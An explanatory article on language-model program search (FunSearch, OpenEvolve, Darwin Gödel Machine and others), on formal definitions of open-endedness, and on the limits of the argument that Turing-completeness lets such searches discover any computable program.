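# Open-ended program search with language models: the Turing-completeness argument and its limits

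## How language models search for programs

Program search with a language model is a method for finding computer programs that do well on some test. The model writes candidate programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the next prompt includes the better ones for the model to build on. Researchers have used this method since about 2022 on open problems in mathematics, on scheduling and routing software, and on the design of other AI systems.

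Programming languages are Turing-complete, which means roughly that a programmer can write in them anything that any computer can do. People who build program-search systems often argue that such a search could therefore, in principle, find any algorithm, simulated world or agent (a program that acts on its own towards some end). Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on how the search works.

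### The propose-and-test loop

Someone first has to supply a starting program, which may be trivial, and an *evaluator*, a test that scores each candidate program. *EvoMaestro* (2026) gives two conditions for using the method: solutions must be executable programs, and a computable, reasonably reliable metric must exist for scoring them. Planning a delivery route meets both conditions because a program can produce a route and a computer can add up its length. Writing a good novel doesn't meet the second condition unless some metric can stand in for the reader's judgement.

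After that, one round looks much the same in most systems. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) breaks a round of OpenEvolve, an open-source system, into six steps:

1. Pick an earlier program, the parent, from the *archive*, the stored collection of earlier candidates.
2. Build a prompt from the parent and a few other programs in the archive.
3. Send the prompt to the *proposer*, here a language model, which returns an edit to the parent's code.
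4. Apply the edit to get a new candidate.
5. Run the evaluator on the candidate.
6. Store the candidate if it passes the tests and beats the program that currently holds its place in the archive.

The fixed procedure around the model, which selects parents, calls the proposer, runs the evaluator and updates the archive, is the *outer loop*.

In most of these systems the model is *frozen*, meaning that its weights do not change during the search, so earlier results can influence later ones only through the prompt. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system with a very plain prompt. The prompt contains two earlier versions of a function, version 0 (the lower-scoring) and version 1, followed by only the heading of version 2, whose body the model fills in. Other prompts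 include more human advice. The circle-packing prompt in *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives eight hints, including that the best layout probably mixes circle sizes and that SciPy, a Python library for numerical work, has useful optimisation functions.

Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *DeltaEvolve*, tested which part of the prompt improves the results. They ran five tasks in the usual way, then with the scores blanked out of the prompt, then with the earlier programs picked at random. Blanking the scores made little difference (2.58 against 2.64 on the first task). Picking programs at random lowered the result on all five tasks, to 1.43 on the first. The model therefore seems to improve programs mainly by varying good examples, and the scores matter because they are used to choose those examples.

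A search that always picks the best program as parent can get stuck refining one decent idea. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) offers an adjustable rule that ranks the programs by score and picks the program at rank $r$ with probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ every program has the same chance, and as $\alpha$ grows the choice narrows to the current best. Weaker programs are worth keeping because some of them are *stepping stones*, intermediate results that make a later discovery easier whatever their own score. FunSearch maintains variety by splitting its archive into "islands" that develop separately. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the top program of a surviving island.

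### Two rounds of circle packing

A popular test problem is to place 26 circles of any size in a unit square, without overlaps, to maximise the sum of their radii. The evaluator is easy to write. It checks that every circle lies inside the square and that the distance between any two centres is at least the sum of the two circles' radii. If both checks pass, the score is the sum of all 26 radii.

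*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reprints OpenEvolve's starting program, which places 26 circles in a square: one in the middle, eight in a ring around it, sixteen in an outer ring and the last in a corner. The outer ring is too wide for the square, so the program moves its circles back to 0.01 from the walls, which limits their radius to 0.01. Working through the code by hand gives a score of about 0.96. The system's announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), gives the starting score as about 1.87, which does not match the published code.

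The process is easier to follow in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026), which logs consecutive rounds of a smaller system of about 400 lines of Python. The task is to pack twelve different numbers of circles, from 26 to 114, and the twelve scores are added together. The starting program scatters the circles at random, shifts them to remove overlaps, computes the best radii for those positions, and tries again from a new scatter. It scored 59.39 in total.

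In round 1, the prompt contained the rules of the problem, the full source code of the starting program, a table of scores, and a request for one idea and one complete replacement program. Claude Fable 5.1 returned a program that disturbs a good layout, improves it again, and then fine-tunes the circles that touch. The starting program had instead started afresh each time. The evaluator ran the new program on all twelve targets, with a limit of 120 seconds each, and a separate checker recomputed every sum. The new total was 59.49, so this program became the parent.

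The round 2 prompt therefore contained the round 1 program, along with a record of its idea and result. The model's next version added a pool of good layouts, a more efficient overlap calculation and moves that adapt during the run. It scored 59.66 and replaced the round 1 program.

Round 3 produced no usable code, and the loop discarded the program from round 6 because it did not beat its parent. After fourteen rounds and $27.72 in model fees, the total was 59.98, about 1% above the start. The starting program had already broken all ten of the records that Sander's title attributes to the system. The system is a minimal version of the loop because it keeps only the best program so far and has no archive of alternatives.

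Edits can also replace a program's whole approach. In OpenEvolve's own run on 26 circles, the program had switched from rings to a hexagonal layout by generation 10 (score 2.18) and to a grid by generation 100 (2.32). The final program uses a numerical optimiser for the whole problem and specifies almost no layout itself. It scores 2.634, just below the 2.635 that Google DeepMind had reported for AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor to FunSearch. The designer helped with the last jump by rewriting the prompt partway through to suggest optimisation techniques.

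### From genetic programming to FunSearch

Genetic programming, a decades-old field that long predates language models, copies programs, changes the copies at random and keeps those that score well. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) name two things that held it back. Researchers often had to specify by hand which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which limited the programs it could produce. Random changes also tend to break code, because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running, whereas a small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour only a little.

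To address this, they let a language model make the changes. The model was small by today's standards, with 300 million parameters. It had been trained on records of GitHub edits to predict an edit from a file and a short message such as "Changed parameters in make_walker function". To compare it with random mutation, they planted up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd. Each method had to repair all the bugs in one step. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs. With five bugs, random mutation never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, while the language model could still fix all five.

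The main experiment evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots out of masses and springs, a domain absent from the model's training data. Starting from a few crude hand-written designs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working walkers, with 1,024,000 evaluations per run. Lehman and colleagues also trained the model further on its own successful edits, and it improved considerably.

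FunSearch followed in December 2023, applying a frozen language model to an open problem about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a row of digits 0, 1 or 2, in which no three add up to zero (counting modulo 3, position by position). Mathematicians want to find the largest one for each row length. FunSearch used a fixed, human-written program that builds a cap set greedily, always adding the highest-priority vector that does not break the rule, and searched only for the priority function. For rows of eight digits, it found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before.

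FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from the model, according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, and only four of their 140 runs on the eight-digit problem reached 512. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports that a related construction took FunSearch 2 million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

AlphaEvolve extended the approach from single functions to whole codebases. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) lists OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve, GigaEvo and CodeEvolve among the open-source frameworks that have followed. These frameworks need far fewer samples, at least on some problems. For example, ShinkaEvolve found a better packing of 26 circles than AlphaEvolve's within 150 samples. Most of the frameworks still get each candidate program from a single request to the model. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead lets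 an agent run its own experiments between official scorings.

### What Turing-complete means

A language is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that any computer can perform, given unlimited time and memory. It needs only a way to store and change data with no fixed limit on the amount, and a way to repeat or skip steps depending on the data. Python and nearly every other general-purpose programming language have both, so they can all compute the same things.

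The format that describes the walking robots is not Turing-complete. Each Python program outputs a parts list, which for the simplest square walker contains five joints with their coordinates and eight connections between them. The list has no instructions for repeating a step or choosing between steps. A simulator can build a robot from it, but the list does not compute anything.

A plain list can describe every walker that the Python programs can, since the programs always output such a list. Python is more compact, however. To get from one square to a heavy robot made of many squares, the search had to come up with a loop or a function that calls another, which takes a much shorter edit in a program than the equivalent change to a list. Turing-completeness matters more when the search is for something that must itself compute. A sorting algorithm, for example, has to handle inputs of any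 length, which no finite table of answers can do.

The condition about unlimited time and memory never holds in an actual search. FunSearch, for instance, discards any program that overruns its limits.

### Searching with and without a final goal

Circle packing has a final goal. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the search is after

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} R(p),$$

the program $p$, out of the space of programs $\mathcal{P}$, to which the evaluator $R$ gives the highest score. The space of candidates that a search can represent is its *search space*. Some packing of 26 circles is the best one, and a search that has found it has nothing left to do.

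An open-ended search has no such end point and should keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. In technology, too, inventions lead to others that the original inventors presumably didn't have in mind. Lehman and colleagues give the example of the door, which created an opportunity for the key, which in turn created one for the lock pick.

Their own experiment lies in between. Its outer loop uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts the walkers into a grid of boxes by height, width and mass and keeps the one that travels farthest in each box. The search has no single target walker, but the grid has only 1,728 boxes. From nearly all the starting designs, the search filled the grid, and after that it could only replace a walker with one in the same box that travelled farther. People also use the term "open-ended" loosely. Lange and colleagues put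 it in the subtitle of *ShinkaEvolve*, though each of their four test problems has a set score to improve.

### Expressible, reachable, findable

The Turing-completeness claim is that the search space contains a given program, but a search still has to find it. A program is *expressible* if the search space contains it. It is *reachable* if the proposer and the outer loop together give it a probability above zero. It is *findable* if the search is likely to produce and recognise it within a realistic budget.

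FunSearch's set-up can express every cap set. If a priority function gives 1 to the members of the set and 0 to all other vectors, the greedy program adds the members first, and it gets them all because they never conflict with one another. The 512-vector cap set was therefore expressible before any search began, and four runs showed that it was also reachable. Whether it was findable depends on how many runs the budget allows. Four of 140 runs succeeded, so a single run has about a 3% chance, and it takes some 24 runs to make success more likely than failure.

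The search cannot reach every program that Python can express. Sander's loop, for example, stops each candidate after 120 seconds per target, so it would never keep a valid circle-packing program that needs an hour before it outputs anything.

The five-bug test shows the difference between a reachable program and a findable one. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially rather than dropping to zero at once, so random mutation could probably reach the full repair, but could not find it in 100,000 attempts. The repair became findable when a language model proposed the edits. Both methods edited the same function towards the same correct version, so the difference came from the proposer, not from what the programming language could express.

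## What makes a search open-ended

Judging whether a search is open-ended requires first defining what counts as new and what it means for an observer to learn from it.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, but found very few attempts to define it. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, have debated the idea for longer. According to *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), they largely agree on what open-endedness looks like (new adaptations keep appearing and complexity keeps growing) but agree less on what produces it.

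### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) provides a definition that several later papers have adopted. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as a program or a game strategy.

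Call the artifact that appears at time $T$ $X_T$. By an earlier time $t$ the observer has seen the first $t$ artifacts and has built a model from them, $\hat{X}_t$, which predicts later ones. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly the model from time $t$ predicts the artifact at time $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever is random in the system. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

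In words: freeze the observer's model at any time $t$ and pick any later artifact. There must be another artifact, later still, which the frozen model predicts worse. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An observer who has seen more of the sequence must predict any given artifact better than an observer who has seen less.

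Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student reading another research lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still, so the papers are novel. They are learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the next one.

It is worth trying the formulas on something simpler. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every second and takes one step east for heads or one step west for tails. The artifacts are the walker's successive positions, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. After $t$ tosses the best forecast of any later position is the present one, and the expected loss works out at exactly $T-t$:

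| | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast after 1 toss | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Forecast after 2 tosses | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Forecast after 3 tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses grow along every row and shrink down every column, so the walk is both novel and learnable. It therefore meets the formal definition of open-endedness, although most people would soon find it boring.

Hughes and colleagues answer that the choice of loss reflects what the observer finds interesting, so an observer who does not care where the walker stands would choose a different loss. The observer has to fix the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, it could discard the system's artifacts and score its own inventions instead. This seems a fair reply, but it means that telling discoveries from drift depends mostly on the choice of loss.

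The learnability condition is also strict as written. Every additional artifact has to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single uninformative paper from the lab would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which the probability that more history fails to lower the loss only has to stay below some small $\delta$.

### Television noise and the choice of observer

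A television that shows random noise is not open-ended, even though it never repeats a picture. Once an observer has learned the overall distribution of the noise, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the noise does not meet the novelty criterion.

Now suppose a remote control occasionally switches the television to a new, arbitrary random distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, so the system can be novel. But it is not learnable, because the old channels carry no information about the next one, and watching for longer does not help the observer predict it.

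Hughes and colleagues apply the noise argument to language models too. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually has nothing left to learn from it. But they note that the model's output also depends on its prompt. A loop that keeps adding new material to the prompt, and checks the results against an outside measure of validity, could in principle keep recombining ideas. The argument about fixed training data therefore does not rule out an open-ended search built around a frozen model.

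AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, is their main positive example. The artifacts are the successive strategies it produced during training. Experts found them novel because AlphaGo won with moves a professional would hardly ever play. Experts could also learn from these strategies and improve their results against the program. Further training kept producing strategies that beat even players who had studied the earlier ones.

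Whether AlphaGo counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle that knows perfect play, and only predicts how each strategy will fare against its own, would never find anything novel. An average club player would find the strategies novel earlier in training than an expert would, but at some point could no longer work out what to learn from them. Novelty and learnability also don't guarantee that a search is thorough. Researchers have since found strategies that amateurs can learn and that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

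The observer can be part of the system. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) train an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. They alternate between generating teammates with whom the agent does badly and training the agent to do better with them. They call the procedure open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, with the teammates as artifacts and the agent as observer. A person watching the same run might lose interest in the new teammates much sooner.

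### Two other definitions

Sigaud and colleagues give a weaker definition, which does not require the observer to learn anything. Under it, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, the process will generate a token (their word for an artifact) after $t$ that is new to that observer. The observer may be a person or an algorithm with some measure of novelty.

An open-ended process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct tokens, because however many have appeared, at least one more must appear later. The grid in Lehman and colleagues' search for walking robots has a fixed number of boxes, so that search is not open-ended if the observer counts a walker as new only when it fills an empty box.

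Sigaud and colleagues point out that the definition includes some trivial cases. An agent that has to count to ever higher numbers faces an open-ended series of goals, and so does a robot that has to travel at ever higher speeds, even if each increase is smaller than the last and the speeds approach a maximum. They suggest either using a more demanding observer, who accepts only what is "interestingly new", or requiring the process to generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals of one kind.

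Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, were after something different. They take open-endedness to be the continual production of novelty and ask what a world must be like for evolution to achieve it. They propose four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to develop and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
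2. New individuals must create new opportunities to meet the criterion. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must themselves decide how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must be unbounded in principle.

Soros and Stanley present all four conditions as hypotheses and leave open whether they are sufficient together. Tim Taylor has drawn up another list of requirements for evolving systems. Soros and Stanley tested the condition about new opportunities in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Each creature starts in the centre and can reproduce only if it finds a spot whose colours roughly match its own and plants itself there. At first only the coloured borders offer suitable spots, but planted creatures stay in place, and later creatures can plant themselves among them.

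In the control runs the creatures could not sense one another, so no new spots opened up. The creatures spread out and diversified over 50,000 reproductions in all ten normal runs but in none of the ten control runs. Their paths also varied much more in the normal runs, scoring on the paper's measure 1,273 against 380 in one world and 1,579 against 625 in the other. The experiment did not test the other three conditions and gives no reason to think that the normal runs would have diversified forever, but it suggests that creatures soon stagnate if they cannot build on each other's presence.

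Some systems are open-ended under one definition but not another. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended for a human expert, but its neural network has a fixed size, so it appears to fail Soros and Stanley's fourth condition. The switched television is open-ended under Sigaud and colleagues' definition if the observer counts each channel as new, but not under Hughes and colleagues' definition. The definitions differ partly because they have different purposes. Soros and Stanley were looking for the causes of open-ended evolution, whereas the observer-based definitions describe only a system's output and also apply to systems that do not evolve.

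### A program that prints every program

It is easy to write a program that prints every Python program in order of length, and alphabetically within each length. The program generates every string of one character, then every string of two characters, and so on, and prints those that Python accepts as valid. Every possible Python program will eventually appear in the output, including the best one for packing 26 circles.

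An observer who has not spotted the rule may find the output novel and may learn from it. Once the observer spots the rule, the loss $\ell(t,T)$ is zero for every later program. Novelty would require some later program with a loss above zero, and learnability would require the loss to fall below zero, so both conditions fail. The observer can even know a program before it is printed. The 2021 paper *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* describes a real enumeration of this kind, sorted from the shortest programs to the longest, in which each valid program has exactly one position number and one can work out the program from the number.

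The printer is open-ended for a naive observer under Sigaud and colleagues' definition, since every program differs from all the earlier ones. This is the counting example with programs in place of numbers. The printer meets only one of Soros and Stanley's conditions, the one about unbounded size. Python's parser does reject some strings, but the programs do not reproduce or choose what to interact with, and printing one creates no opportunity for another. The encoding of the creatures in Chromaria's control runs also put no limit on complexity, and evolution still stagnated.

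A search space that contains everything therefore does not make a search open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, reach a related conclusion by another route. They object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting any better at anything, and propose to measure how much an agent must know about its environment to do as well as it does. The *bit-equivalent* of an average reward $\rho$ is

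$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ is the agent's choice of action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for that action, and $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ is the amount of information that the choice reflects about those facts. So $B_\rho$ is the least information with which an agent could earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in such a way that the bit-equivalent, averaged over the run, grows in proportion to time.

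An agent facing an endless row of slot machines, each with an unknown average payout unrelated to the others, has infinitely many options. But by time $T$ it has tried at most $T$ machines, and all the untried ones look alike. Knowing which machine to pull therefore provides at most $\log T$ units of information, which grows far too slowly for the environment to be open-ended.

Zhu and Van Roy contrast this with an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the reward when it is on, and that amount is typically negative. An agent can flip any finite number of switches at once. It must learn which ones are worth turning on, and what it learns about one switch stays useful when it moves on to the next. This environment is open-ended as long as the agent keeps trying to learn about more switches. An agent that confines itself to the first $M$ switches can never exceed a bit-equivalent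 of $M \log 2$.

Zhu and Van Roy note that their result covers only simple environments in which actions do not change the situation. The comparison is still useful for program search, because there are endlessly many Python programs to try, just as there are endlessly many machines in the row. Whether a search can keep improving depends on whether good programs have parts or ideas that carry over to better ones.

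One may object that the printer is too easy to dismiss, since a search loop with a frozen model and a fixed random seed is also a fixed program whose code and starting state determine its whole output. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue that no system with fixed rules and a fixed starting point can generate a history containing irreducible new information. If so, an observer with unlimited computing power could predict the search loop just as it predicts the printer.

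Actual observers have limited computing power. A large number determines its factors, but someone who knows the number may still need an enormous computation to find them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses this example to distinguish what a program's input determines from what is available to an observer with limited computing power. The rule behind the printer takes a minute to understand and gives any later program directly. But an observer who knows the complete code of a search loop may have no faster way to learn what it will find than to run it. A fully determined search can therefore still produce results that are new to the people watching it, at least for a while.

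### Whether open-endedness can be measured

*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* summarises a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that sorts novelty into three kinds by comparing it with a model of the system. *Variation* is a new instance of a type already in the model. *Innovation* changes the model, for example by adding a new type. *Transformation* introduces a new concept that changes the terms people use to write such models. An open-ended system must keep producing innovations and transformations, because variation alone only explores a space that existed from the start.

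Whether a program search has found something new or only a variation depends on the model used to classify its discoveries. If the model is "the set of all Python programs", every discovery is a variation, because the search can only write Python programs. In a model of circle-packing methods, a discovery can be a new type of method, as when OpenEvolve's program moved from fixed rings and grids to a numerical optimiser.

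Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham go further and doubt that anyone can quantify open-endedness at all. Any measure relies on a model of how the system behaves, and a truly open-ended system will eventually do something the model does not cover. They would rather researchers focus on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness. Channon and colleagues describe them as starting with general measures and then devising new ones for the particular innovations that appear. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies a simulated society of language-model agents, raises the same problem with definitions, most of which require researchers to name the relevant entities and dimensions beforehand.

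Hughes and colleagues disagree, arguing that we can measure open-endedness once we fix the observer. If the observers are people, an experimenter can test how well they predict the system's next artifact. A language model could also serve as the judge. They suggest that the choice of observer need not be arbitrary if all reasonable observers end up predicting in roughly the same ideal way.

This answers the complaint that the notion is merely subjective, but it is less clear whether it answers Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument. The observer has to fix the loss in advance, and a loss that compares only the colours of creatures in a simulated world will miss the first one that learns to signal by moving. A broad observer, such as a person who may notice anything, avoids this problem better than a formula does, but different people may notice different things. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017),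 in *Open-endedness*, give the example of bicycle gears, which are an innovation only in a world that has hills, and only if someone wants to climb them.

### Finite and infinite open-endedness

Both observer-based definitions refer to an infinite future, so no experiment can confirm that a system meets them. Hughes and colleagues therefore add a time horizon $\tau$. A system is *infinitely* open-ended for an observer if it remains open-ended however large $\tau$ becomes, and *finitely* open-ended if the conditions hold for $t$ and $T$ below some particular $\tau$. (The less predictable artifact $T'$ has to be allowed to fall outside the window, since the last artifact inside it has no successor there.)

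Someone who reads ever harder articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia gets a finitely open-ended sequence. Now and then an article is more surprising than any before it, and what the reader has already learned helps them predict later articles. Eventually the reader's memory fills up. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, so a longer reading history stops improving prediction, and learnability fails. With a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would probably finish all the articles before forgetting any, and novelty would fail instead. A reader with a larger memory would get further through Wikipedia as a whole, but would still run out of articles on the narrow subject at the same point.

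AdA, a Google DeepMind agent from 2023, learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its training favoured the tasks it could learn most from. A person trying to predict its abilities would have seen it master new and harder tasks as training went on, in an order that made some sense, but the novelty began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and size of the agent's network. Making the agent larger and adding tasks both allowed it to cope with a wider range of worlds, which supports their explanation. They class AdA as finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month, and expect that with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended.

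The variants stopped surprising anyone before the agent had seen all twenty-five billion of them. The number of possible artifacts sets only an upper limit on how long a system can stay open-ended. AlphaGo has such a limit too, because a network with a fixed number of weights, each stored to a fixed precision, has finitely many possible settings and so cannot produce new strategies forever.

Sigaud and colleagues suggest a practical test, which involves plotting the number of new goals an agent has found against time and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it flattens towards a constant. The result is only as reliable as the extrapolation, and a curve from AdA's first weeks would presumably have passed the test.

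### Open-ended processes and open-ended problems

People often use "open-ended problem" to mean only a task with no known best answer, such as packing 26 circles into a square. A best packing does exist, however, and its sum of radii cannot be much larger than the 2.635 that the systems described above have already reached. The circles' total area cannot exceed that of the square, which limits the sum to $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88.

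An open-ended process keeps producing new things rather than aiming at a best answer. Stanley and colleagues contrast an ordinary machine-learning run, which ends when it has solved its problem or failed to, with evolution on Earth, which has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years. They write that researchers who build open-ended algorithms usually have no particular problem in mind. Sigaud and colleagues do give "open-ended problem" a strict definition, but it requires an unending supply of something new, such as goals or tasks, so a single hard task does not qualify, however long it stays unsolved.

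Whether FunSearch counts as open-ended can also depend on which artifacts one watches. Hughes and colleagues count its mathematical discoveries among the achievements of existing open-ended systems. If the artifacts are record sizes for cap sets with rows of eight digits, the search cannot stay open-ended forever, because only 6,561 such rows exist and the record can rise only a limited number of times. If the artifacts are the programs that build the sets, a mathematician might keep learning from new ones after the record has stopped rising. However, FunSearch's evaluator scores only the size of the set, so the search does not select programs for what a mathematician could learn from them.

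## The Turing-completeness argument, step by step

Designers of program-search systems often start from the search space when they explain what their systems could find. This section covers what they write and what else they would have to assume.

### The argument in its authors' words

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, search for agents. A language model, the "meta agent", writes each new agent as a short Python program, which may itself call a language model many times, for example to draft an answer, criticise it and try again. Most programming languages are Turing-complete, they point out, so searching in code "theoretically enables an ADAS algorithm to discover *any* possible agentic systems". (ADAS abbreviates the paper's title.)

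Later papers apply the argument to other artifacts. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and says that Python gives it "the potential to build any computable machine". *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses the same phrase about a hyperagent, a single program that solves tasks and rewrites itself, including the part that does the rewriting. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) searches for memory designs, which determine what an agent stores and how it looks things up. It also cites Python's Turing-completeness to explain why its search could in theory discover every such design. Jeff Clune is an author of all four papers, so they did not reach this conclusion independently.

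Hu and colleagues mostly hedge, with words such as "theoretically", "potential" and "in principle". But they define the search space as determining which systems "can be represented and thus discovered", and the step from "represented" to "discovered" is questionable, though easy to miss. A search cannot discover a system that its search space leaves out, but it may never discover some of the systems that the space includes.

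### Darwin Completeness

The idea goes back at least to *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), which predates the use of language models to write the candidates. Clune proposed building an algorithm that learns to produce general AI, instead of designing the AI by hand. The algorithm would have to learn network architectures and learning methods, and also generate the environments in which agents learn. He considered generating the environments the hardest part.

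Clune and his colleagues had already built POET, a system that invents obstacle courses for a simulated robot and trains robots to cross them. POET describes each course by a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps and the height of the tree stumps. It can never produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess, because no setting of those numbers describes one. Clune wanted an encoding without such limits. He suggested the name *Darwin Complete*, by analogy with "Turing Complete", for an encoding that can create any possible learning environment, including all those that made Darwinian evolution successful.

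His own candidate was a neural network that generates training data or whole environments for another network. Recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back into themselves, are Turing-complete, so he concluded that such a generator could in theory create anything from image-classification tasks to virtual worlds with sound, touch and smell. So far it had produced strange-looking images from which a second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than it did from real images.

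Clune warned that these generators might be so expressive that their search space would be intractable, and suggested confining them to a physics simulator. He also wrote that he did not know what an open-ended environment generator should be rewarded for.

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) replaced the neural encoding with Python in *OMNI-EPIC*. A language model writes the code for each environment, an approach that "could potentially create any computable environment". They repeat Clune's warning that the search may be intractable or even impossible, and their system writes code for only one physics simulator.

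### Five premises

The conclusion that an open-ended search could discover anything computable needs five premises:

1. Code can express every computable artifact.
2. The proposer can reach every program.
3. The search finds valuable programs within its budget.
4. The evaluator recognises valuable programs when they appear.
5. The process does not run out of new things to find.

Turing-completeness supports only the premise about what code can express. The argument's other premises can fail even when the programs are written in Python, which is Turing-complete. A proposer that only changes the numbers in existing code will never add a loop. A proposer that generates random characters can reach every program, but hardly any of its output will run. An evaluator that gives every program the same score cannot distinguish better programs from worse ones. And a search for the best circle packing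 still has an end point.

An open-ended search needs some version of all five premises, but they can be weaker than the ones stated here. For example, it could search only some of the programs and still go on forever, if that part of the space were rich enough.

**Expression.** Taken literally, this premise is very strong. A Python program can include a language model, with billions of weights written out as numbers, so "any computable machine" includes language models better than the one proposing the programs. Zhang and colleagues imagine Darwin Gödel Machine agents that train a new model, but they left this for future work because of the computation it would require. Their agents all use frozen models.

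Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a limit on what an agent can gain by editing its own code. Suppose an agent starts with certain resources and revises itself by computable steps, and may also revise the procedure that makes the revisions. Any yes-or-no question that one of its later versions can always answer was already computable from the original resources. Self-modification may still make good programs much easier to find, and Lu notes that the theorem puts no upper limit on practical improvement.

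In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. The paper says this ensures "that any path to improvement remains feasible given sufficient compute", and Xiong and colleagues make a similar point about their memory designs. But the language model must also have some chance of writing the right edit, and a rule for selecting parents cannot guarantee that. The Darwin Gödel Machine also discards agents that fail to compile or can no longer edit code, so it cannot follow a path that leads through one of them.

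Xiong and colleagues' search produced 43 memory designs in 11 steps. Because they considered the code space too vast for the meta agent to construct every basic function efficiently, they gave it a template with two main functions, one for updating the memory and one for retrieving from it. Hu and colleagues likewise supply a framework of under 100 lines, so the meta agent writes only one function per agent. Both groups claim all of Python as their search space, but the code they supply steers the model toward a small part of it.

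**Recognition.** An evaluator can pass the wrong program even when all its tests are correct. Adapting an example of Lu's, suppose we want a program that looks at the last two binary digits of a number and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is a 1. We test it on 3, 5 and 6:

| Number | In binary | Wanted program | Program that copies the third digit from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
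| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The copying program passes all three tests but fails on the number 1. Better tests are easy to choose here because we know what the two programs do. Lu proves that no algorithm can choose them for every pair of programs that always halt. It would have to return a finite list of tests such that, if the two programs agree on the list, they agree on every input. So the right program can be in the search space, and even in the archive, while the evaluator cannot distinguish it from a wrong one.

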